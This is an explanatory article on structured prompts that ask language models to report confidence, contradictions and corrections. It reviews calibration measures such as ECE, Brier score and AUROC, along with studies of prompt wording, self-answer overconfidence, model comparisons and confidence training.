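# Structured prompts that ask language models to report uncertainty, contradiction and error

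## What a structured prompt asks a model to report about its answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text in useful ways. A person steers it with an instruction called a prompt. Its answers usually read well whether or not they are true, so people who rely on them want some sign of which ones to trust. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model. A structured prompt tells the model to add labelled parts to its answer, such as how likely the answer is to be right, whether two of its statements conflict, or what needs correcting.

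A prompt frame is the fixed template that lists the parts an answer must contain. An output tag is a labelled part of the output, such as [Confidence: 80%], and the figure or phrase in that tag is the model's stated confidence. A reliability signal is any feature of the output that someone uses to judge whether to trust the answer. Tags are reliability signals, and so is the agreement among several answers to one question. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications on how models state uncertainty and found that 78% relied on prompts to elicit it and that 61% of methods used numbers.

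### How a model writes a tag

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, prompt included, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

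$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, says that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. Researchers call the intermediate results, which are numbers, activations. Anthropic describes the internal state of one of its models just before a response as a long list of these numbers. Users see the tokens a model produces but not its activations.

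The model generates a confidence tag the same way it generates the rest of its answer, one token at a time. After "[Confidence:", it might assign a probability of 0.4 to "90", 0.3 to "95" and 0.1 to "80", and the software picks one of the possible tokens. The program does not measure confidence separately. The "90" in the tag is also a different quantity from the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) therefore treats a number sampled from the model's written answer and the total probability of the answer's tokens as separate measures.

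The confidence a model writes in a tag can refer to the claim itself, while token probability measures how likely a particular wording is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that each paraphrase of a claim may have a low probability when many are possible, even if the model's answer is sound. A false sentence can also have a high token probability. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false.

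When a tag follows an answer, the model is rating the text of that answer, whether or not the model wrote it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied.

### A complete frame

The following frame asks for four fields.

```
Answer the question. Fill in all four fields, in this order,
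and write nothing else.

[Answer: one sentence]
[Confidence: the chance that the answer above is correct, 0% to 100%]
[Contradiction: any two statements above that cannot both be true,
 or "none"]
[Correction: a corrected answer if the one above is wrong, or "none"]

Question: A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:25 the same day.
How long is the journey, in hours and minutes and in minutes alone?
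```

An output might look like this (the example is invented):

```
[Answer: The journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, or 145 minutes.]
[Confidence: 95%]
[Contradiction: 2 hours 35 minutes is 155 minutes, so the two
 figures cannot both be right.]
[Correction: The journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, or 155 minutes.]
```

The order of the fields matters because each token depends only on the text before it. The 95% comes before the note of the contradiction, so it applies to the answer with the wrong number of minutes, and the frame has no field for a new figure after the correction. A program that saved the correction with the confidence tag would record 95% for the corrected answer, which the model never rated.

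Published frames vary in scale and wording. The basic prompt of Xiong and colleagues asks for an answer and a confidence in it, and explains that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. Their other versions ask for a confidence for each step of reasoning, or several best guesses with a probability for each. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) includes a frame with a `<confidence>` label and a scale from 0 to 10.

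Software then has to read the tag. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, matched text patterns to extract scores from the outputs of 80 models, and left out every output that broke the required format. This is common practice, but it can skew the results. They also found that the smaller models often ignored instructions and that these faulty outputs were frequently wrong answers as well. A result about tags should therefore include the share of outputs that contained a readable tag.

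### Early history

The first experiments with stated confidence used models that are now several generations old. In May 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to write a line such as "Confidence: 61%" under its answer. They credit Gwern Branwen with a demonstration on trivia questions in 2020. In July 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, showed models of up to 52 billion parameters their own proposed answers and asked whether each was (A) True or (B) False. They measured confidence by the probability of the token for "True" rather than by a written number. Without worked examples in the prompt, that probability was near 50% and a poor guide to accuracy; with examples, it separated right from wrong answers reasonably well. By 2023 the models in wide use were chatbots, which developers had further trained on human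 preferences. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-Chat for written confidence. It was typically closer to actual accuracy than the models' own answer probabilities, which the researchers estimated from ten repeated samples per question. But a month later Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence stated by GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that accuracy was much lower.

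### A proposal for shared meanings

When one program passes such a signal to another, both need to interpret it the same way. *MARC* (2026), an Internet-Draft published in May 2026 by the pseudonymous author c4tz, proposed a common vocabulary. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. This one was intended to be informational, not a standard. Internet-Drafts lapse after at most six months, and this one expired on 4 November 2026.

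MARC's most useful idea, which applies directly to the train example, is to specify what a confidence rating describes. A record contains a confidence band (low, medium or high) and a field, `confidence_target`, that identifies the band's subject: the answer, the wisdom of answering directly, or the choice of action. In the draft's sample record, the system has found the request ambiguous (a score of 0.78) and decides to ask a clarifying question. Its confidence band is "low", which refers to whether a direct answer would be suitable, since no answer exists yet. MARC also separates an estimate made before answering from confidence in the finished answer. It does not try to ensure that the values are true. c4tz writes that a record "is not proof" that its contents are correct, and one system's "high" need not match another's unless both document their thresholds.

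Under the draft's rules, every record must name a main source of uncertainty, and "none" is not allowed even when the remaining doubt is negligible. A receiver therefore cannot tell from this field alone whether there was any uncertainty worth reporting.

### Three explanations of a filled field

The same difficulty affects every output tag. If a model writes [Confidence: 90%], it may be reporting an internal state, imitating how people express doubt, or simply filling in a field that requires a number.

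According to the report explanation, the activations carry some estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and the tag puts that estimate into words. The best early evidence for this comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of problem, such as naming a prime below a given number. Its confidence stayed moderately accurate. To check whether GPT-3 was just using surface cues, they fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model predicted errors less well than GPT-3's stated confidence on both test sets, though only slightly on one (its squared error was 29.7 against GPT-3's 29.0, in percentage terms, and 17.7 against 12.7 on the other).

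They also found that five arbitrary names, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", worked very slightly better as confidence labels than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". People don't use these names to express confidence, so copying human usage cannot explain the result. The names got their meaning from training, which paired each label with GPT-3's measured accuracy on a type of question. A prompt frame alone provides no such pairing, so the finding does not carry over to models that only receive a prompt.

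Xiong and colleagues suggest that models report confidence in multiples of five because they imitate people. Training text contains many statements of confidence with a number attached, and a model may reproduce the number that usually follows a similar sentence. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages and hedging words in several collections of text and found that usage differed strongly between them. "100" appears very often in newspaper articles, where people say they are certain, and "50" is far more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The rank correlation between these counts and the outputs of six commercial models (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation and 1 the same order) ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 for hedging words, but only from 0.06 to 0.47 for confidence values, the kind of output a numerical tag contains. Ulmer and colleagues could not establish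 whether the models had trained on those collections. Their results are suggestive evidence for imitation, though weaker for numbers than for words.

Imitation is hard to rule out because a model that copied a well-calibrated person would look calibrated without reporting anything about its own state. Lin and colleagues concede this possibility but thought it unlikely in their experiment, because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic differ so much from a person's.

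According to the compliance explanation, a model reports uncertainty because the prompt tells it to, and it need not estimate anything or imitate a person to do so. Developers train chat models to follow requests, and leaving the number blank would violate the instruction. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to the six commercial models and varied only the roles in the prompt: an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect before an interrogator, a citizen before a monarch. In the neutral version, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. Under a strict hierarchy, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The accuracy of the stated numbers also varied widely between settings. Since the questions stayed the same, at least part of what the models wrote about their uncertainty came from the roles they were given.

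All three explanations apply to the contradiction and correction fields. A model may write "none" because a check found nothing, because most texts of that kind end by reporting no problems, or because "none" is an easy way to complete the form. It may write a correction because the prompt asked for one, which made a correction likely to come next.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might hold a rough internal estimate and round it to a figure that people like. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If a tag reports an internal state, it should rise and fall with the model's errors from one question to the next, and changing the relevant activations should change the tag. If the model is imitating, the tag should follow topic and phrasing and settle on familiar round numbers. If the model is merely complying, it should fill in the field just as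 readily when there is nothing to report. When stated confidence is nearly the same high value on every item, a pattern known as saturation, it can't help a reader judge any single answer, whatever produced it. Inputs and outputs provide only behavioural evidence on these points, while mechanistic evidence comes from reading or altering the activations.

### Measuring whether a tag tracks errors

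Take $N$ answers. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence of answer $i$ as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when, among all answers tagged with some value $p$, a share $p$ is right: 80% of the answers tagged 80%, and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bins:

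$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is a separate matter, namely whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Tao and colleagues define it as a probability: pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence. With $R$ the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones, and ties counted as half,

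$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Now let three models each answer the same ten questions, with seven answers right and three wrong.

| | Tag on the 7 right answers | Tag on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
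| Model A | 95% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 80% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1 |

Model A's ten answers all fall in one bin, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is 0.25. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10, or 0.27, and nearly all of that comes from the three confident errors. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

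Model B is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of its answers are right. But these identical scores can't help someone who has time to check only three answers choose which three to check. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a simpler example, a system that guesses at random between two options, assigns 50% confidence each time and gets a perfect ECE.

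Model C has the worst ECE of the three. It gave its right answers 80% instead of 100% and its wrong answers 50% instead of 0%, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. Yet a rule that sends every answer below 60% to a human would catch all three errors and hold up none of the seven right answers. The numbers are also easy to repair, because anyone who has seen that 80% from this model means right and 50% means wrong can relabel them. Relabelling cannot help Model B, which gives its right and wrong answers the same number. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, found that the answer probabilities of their preference-trained models looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, the same for three different tests, largely fixed them. A rescaling that keeps the values in order does not change AUROC.

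Model C has the best Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The score still needs a baseline. Assigning all ten answers a confidence equal to the average accuracy, 70%, would score 0.21, the same as Model B. Sicilia and colleagues use this baseline in a Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline's. The skill scores are about −0.30 for A, 0 for B and 0.51 for C. Without a baseline, a low Brier score may only mean that nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. Lin and colleagues left out smaller models because they got so much arithmetic wrong that a confidence of 0% on every question would have looked fairly well calibrated. Even for GPT-3, a single constant confidence did as well as the trained model's varied confidences on multiplication and division problems (15.3 for the constant and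 15.5 for the model, in percentage terms). On problems with several correct answers, the trained model did far better, scoring 22.0 against 34.1 for the constant.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. If one wide bin held all ten of Model C's answers, their average confidence would be 0.71 against an accuracy of 0.70, and the ECE would drop from 0.29 to 0.01 even though no tag had changed. Papers also calculate ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, Ulmer and colleagues use bins of equal width, and Tian and colleagues describe an ECE that uses squared gaps. The column that Tian and colleagues label "AUC" measures how accuracy changes as a system answers more or fewer of the questions, which is different from AUROC. Because of these differences, figures from different papers are seldom comparable to the second decimal.

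Calibration and ranking can also diverge in real models. When Tian and colleagues replaced GPT-4's sampled answer probabilities with its written confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, calibration improved (ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024) but ranking got slightly worse (their measure fell from 0.950 to 0.937). Across the 80 models that Tao and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, ECE and AUROC had little or no correlation. The correlation was weakest when a second model judged confidence from hedging words such as "probably".

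## Confidence stated after an answer

A prompt can ask for confidence as a percentage, a phrase from a ranked list, a set of candidate answers with probabilities, hedges within the prose, or a judgment of the finished answer in a separate turn. Software has to convert each format into a number, and each can fail in different ways.

### Five ways of asking

The simplest request is for a percentage.

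```
Give your answer, then the chance that it is correct.
Answer: [word or phrase]
Confidence: [0% to 100%]
```

The software divides the stated confidence by 100. The usual failure is saturation, where the model reports near-maximum confidence for almost every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.554, barely above chance (0.5).

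A ranked phrase replaces the percentage with words.

```
How likely is it that your answer is correct? Choose one:
almost no chance / unlikely / about even / likely / almost certain
```

A table then assigns a number to each phrase. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from earlier work on how people perceive such words, with 0.02 for "almost no chance", 0.7 for "likely" and 0.95 for "almost certain". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaces seven labels evenly from 0 to 1, so the top label, "very high", counts as 1. The weakness of this format is that the model may not use the phrases in line with the table's numbers.

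A third prompt asks for several answers at once.

```
Give your five best guesses, each with the probability that it is correct.
1. [guess] [probability]
2. [guess] [probability]
...
```

The score is the probability of the top guess. The format is meant to make the model consider alternatives, but it can make the answers much less accurate. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, compared it with an ordinary confidence prompt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% for Gemma-2-9B, from 76% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53% to 7% for Mistral-7B. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points for Gemma and Qwen but fell by 14 for Mistral.

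The confidence can also stay in the prose.

```
Answer in one or two sentences. If you are unsure, make that clear in
your wording, for example with "probably" or "I think".
```

A table of phrases or a second model converts the hedges in an answer to a number. Tao and colleagues used a second model, and across the 80 models they tested, its scores were generally better than the models' stated numbers on both calibration and AUROC. Some of the AUROC for small models had little to do with hedging, though, because the second model tended to rate their faulty outputs as highly uncertain, and those outputs were often wrong anyway.

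The last method is the true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, now usually called P(True).

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false?
```

The score, P(True), is the probability of the "true" token, so the method requires token probabilities, which some commercial services restrict. Xia and colleagues tested it on four sets of factual questions. Averaged over their models, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for stated confidence. However, the score can jump between extremes. Xia and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times, in slightly different words, which electrode is the site of oxidation. The model correctly answered "the anode" every time, but P(True) was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times, while the stated confidence was always 95%.

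### How wording and scale change the number

That example comes from a larger test of how much confidence depends on the prompt. Xia and colleagues tested 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. They worded the request for an answer in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". In a separate test, they kept that request fixed and worded the request for confidence in seven ways. Three versions changed the scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10), others replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases.

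They defined robustness as one minus the typical spread of the confidence values. For question $i$, let $c_{i,m}$ be the confidence under prompt $m$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and count only prompts that led to an equivalent answer:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}_m\,(c_{i,m})$$

Rewording the answer request gave a robustness of 0.986, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Rewording the confidence request gave 0.913, or 8.7 points. The conversion table probably accounts for some of the larger deviation, since a model can write 100% on one scale but the most confident phrase converts to at most 0.95. Switching to phrases changed the ranking of answers more than changing the scale or a single word did. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially when the phrases were given as lettered options.

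Stated confidence can vary widely on a single question even when the average is 0.986. Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti. The model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the answer request, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

A model that writes 95% every time has a perfect robustness of 1, so high robustness doesn't prove that the signal is useful either. To check for this, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured sensitivity, which is how much more confidence varies between conflicting answers than between paraphrases of one answer. Sensitivity averaged 0.228 for P(True) but only 0.057 for stated numbers, so the stated number hardly changed when the answer did.

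They also ran a simulation in which confidence depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. The confidence scores still reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost perfect calibration. A confidence tag can therefore score well on the standard measures without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

### What "very likely" means when a model writes it

Models and people may also use the same phrases differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected values for 115 expressions from psychological studies of how people interpret them. They then fitted a second set of values to GPT-4o's answers on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For each phrase, they looked for the number that best predicted whether answers containing it were right.

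| Phrase | Value for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

On these figures, "I think" was a better sign than "very likely" that GPT-4o was right, which is the reverse of how people read the two phrases. The values are fitted estimates rather than measured accuracies, so the zero for "likely" does not mean that every answer containing the word was wrong. An answer's score is the average over all the phrases in it, a smoothing step pulls the values of similar phrases together, and the training set had only 300 questions from each dataset. The fit also looks coarse, because several phrases got exactly the same value.

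When Duan and colleagues used the table made from people's judgements to convert GPT-4o's hedges on GSM8K to numbers, AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. Fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ. Anyone who converts a model's phrases to numbers should therefore check the table against that model's errors.

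### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test whether models favour their own answers. They took questions from MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, and placed each option in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's. Then they asked the model how likely that option was to be right. They mainly tested six open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B).

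All six models gave higher confidence when the answer appeared as their own. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for ranked phrases. It varied widely by model. For percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed increases of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three methods. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without options, though it was generally smaller.

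Each option appeared in turn as the assistant's answer, so the model would not have chosen most of these "own" answers. Labelling an answer as the assistant's was enough to raise confidence. The printed prompts also differ slightly in wording, for example "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, so the position of the text may not fully explain the increase.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had supplied it before asking for confidence. Averaged over the six models, this lowered the calibration error by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The study's design partly explains the size of the gain. Only one option in four is right, so consistent ratings would total 100% across the four options. Depending on the method, the models' totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options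 appeared as their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. When confidence is this inflated, lowering it for every option improves calibration. Doing so does not necessarily help separate right answers from wrong ones, and the study did not report AUROC, which would measure that.

The design may also explain a disagreement about training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than their base models. Tao and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, a family in both studies, but they measured confidence only in the answer each model chose, after some reasoning, on the harder MMLU-Pro. A tendency to endorse any answer shown harms calibration most when a model rates all four options of a question, because three of them are wrong.

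### How well recent models do

The widest recent comparison is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* by Cacioli (2026). It covers 33 models, which Cacioli ran in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no request to reason first. The study calls its models "frontier" models, but they range from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 1B. This is a selection of the results:

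| Model | Questions scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,500 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 1,500 | 0.793 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,499 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,500 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,500 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,346 | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,500 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,497 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,499 | 0.498 |

The best score, 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, is good enough to help decide which answers to check first, but many errors would still get through. Newer or larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored well below the much smaller GPT-oss-20B, also from OpenAI. The atlas has no figures for models released after April 2026, and scores have changed enough between generations that these may not apply to later models.

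The best models also make few errors, so their scores are less certain. Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the questions correctly, which leaves about 75 wrong answers to rank. The ordering of the 33 models was still fairly stable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions into two halves, the models' scores on one half correlated at 0.87 with their scores on the other.

Average AUROC also varied by subject. It was 0.750 on applied and professional questions, such as law, medicine and accounting, but 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. A single confidence cut-off for deciding which answers to check would therefore tend to work less well on mathematics than on law. These averages are not a reliable guide to any one model, because the pattern across subjects barely repeated between halves of the questions (median correlation 0.16).

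AUROC can rise because a model makes fewer confident errors, even if it has become little better at flagging the errors that remain. Cacioli examined the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model got 83% of those questions right, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the errors, but its confidence on the rest fell by 7.9 points, so it had become better at flagging the errors it still made.

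Twenty of the models had also taken a separate 524-question test in which they had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Their scores on that test did not predict their scores in the atlas (Spearman correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its confidence percentages on MMLU were among the more informative. Three Gemma 3 models passed a basic validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test but were close to chance on MMLU.

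The two tests used different questions and different formats, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. With only 20 models, a true correlation of around 0.4 in either direction would also fit the data. Still, a good result with one kind of prompt doesn't remove the need to test the prompt a system will actually use.

### Reasoning, field order and strict formats

Many prompts ask the model to reason before it answers. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on academic, trivia and maths questions by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." Averaged over four models, calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.166 and AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.692.

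Most of the fall in calibration error probably came from better answers. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy rose by 0.286 and calibration error fell by 0.301. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 0.281 and the error fell by 0.303. A model that always states about 95% confidence becomes better calibrated just by getting more answers right. The AUROC gains of about 0.1 for both models are better evidence that the confidence tags themselves improved. Two models that already reason by default did not become better calibrated. The error rose from 0.101 to 0.105 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.179 for gpt-oss-20B.

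Tao and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration, and that this benefit did not depend on higher accuracy. Qwen3 models were better calibrated with their reasoning mode on than off at every size tested. Across all the models in the study, those that reason were much better calibrated than those that don't, but only modestly better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

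There is less evidence on field order. The best example comes from the five-guess test, in which Mistral-7B wrote a ranked list of guesses and then an explanation. Xu and colleagues noticed that the explanation sometimes reached the right answer after the model had already listed a different number as its top guess. This is a good reason to put the reasoning first, but the observation comes from one small model. None of the studies described here swapped the answer and confidence fields while keeping everything else the same.

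They also do not settle whether JSON, a format of named fields that programs can read easily, changes confidence or accuracy. Duan and colleagues found that adding hedges did not noticeably reduce accuracy on GSM8K, but they required JSON both with and without the hedges, so their comparison cannot show the effect of JSON itself.

A more immediate risk of strict formats, seen in the atlas, is that the tag may be missing. The atlas prompt required replies in exactly two labelled lines, but GPT-oss-120B left out a readable confidence on 980 of 1,500 questions, and the software filled each gap with 50. The first version of the atlas treated those values as the model's own and reported an AUROC of 0.530, near chance. Cacioli removed them in the second version, and AUROC on the remaining 518 answers was 0.800. The model was about 90% accurate whether or not it supplied a tag, so here the format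 led to missing confidence data but not to fewer correct answers. However, the 518 answers are not a random sample, because the share of missing tags varied by subject.

Reasoning text can cause a similar mistake. For DeepSeek-R1, the software took the first number after "Confidence:". On 82 questions, that number was a provisional figure from the reasoning, and the final figures were about five points higher on average. Correcting this changed AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766, but a system that acts on individual answers would have used the wrong confidence figure for those questions.

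### Giving the model a record of its past calibration

Fang and colleagues tried to improve the number by showing the model how well it had done before. In their method, REHEARSE, a model first plays 50 rounds of a game. Each round has a four-option question about a common misconception, and the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. Its score is

$$30\log_2(4c)\ \text{if right},\qquad 30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)\ \text{if wrong}.$$

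A confidence of 25%, which is a pure guess, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 5 more points than at 90%, but a wrong one loses 187 in total.

This is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns about 19 points on average, stating 90% earns about 13, and stating 99% loses about 14.

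After the game, the method begins every new prompt with the full round-by-round record and a note on whether the model has been overconfident. It also adds the request to think step by step. The table shows averages over the four models and three sets of questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
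| Reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Record and reasoning | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues correctly report that the full method cuts the calibration error by 58%, but most of that reduction comes from reasoning alone. Adding the record to the reasoning reduced the error by a further 0.036 and slightly lowered AUROC. For o3-mini, the full method reduced the error from 0.101 to 0.087, but AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. So the record seems to shift the confidence scores to a better overall level without making them more useful for identifying errors.

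The proof about the scoring rule applies only to someone who tries to maximise the score. REHEARSE doesn't train the model to do this, but only gives it a text that contains past scores. The game also needs questions with known answers, although these can come from a different subject.

### Asking about wrong alternatives

The inflated totals on MMLU suggest discounting a model's confidence in an answer when it also gives high confidence to others that cannot all be right. DiNCo, a method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, builds on this idea. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the model generates plausible wrong answers, and the method adjusts the original confidence in light of them. The aim is to correct for suggestibility, the tendency to accept whatever answer the prompt proposes.

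A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a model gives 90% to Canberra as the capital of Australia and, when asked separately about other cities, gives 10% to Sydney and 0% to Melbourne. Canberra's share of the total is 90%, so the figure doesn't change. If the model instead gives 80% to Sydney and 70% to Melbourne, Canberra's share falls to 90/240, or 38%. Asking only about Canberra would not distinguish the two cases, because the model gives it 90% in both.

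Checking each answer takes more work because of the extra questions. The calculation also depends on the alternatives being plausible and distinct in meaning, because a paraphrase of the right answer would unfairly lower the score and an absurd alternative would add nothing.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The methods so far leave the model itself unchanged. ConfTuner, by Li and colleagues, trains it with a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule too. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

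$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so unlike in REHEARSE, the scoring rule directly shapes what the model writes. Training requires knowing only whether each answer was right, not the correct confidence for each question. It also requires access to the model's weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

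Cacioli tried a different kind of training on Gemma 3 4B, the model that gave near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. Cacioli wanted to teach the model to state, with a single answer, a confidence that would otherwise have to be estimated from ten. To do this, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training examples paired the model's most frequent answer with that target.

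Cacioli preregistered the plan, including a rule that only questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right could enter the training set. The experiment failed. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered decision rule required stopping. The cause, found afterwards, was the filter, which had removed 893 questions, most of which the model never answered correctly, and with them nearly all the low confidence targets. Almost every remaining example had a target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%.

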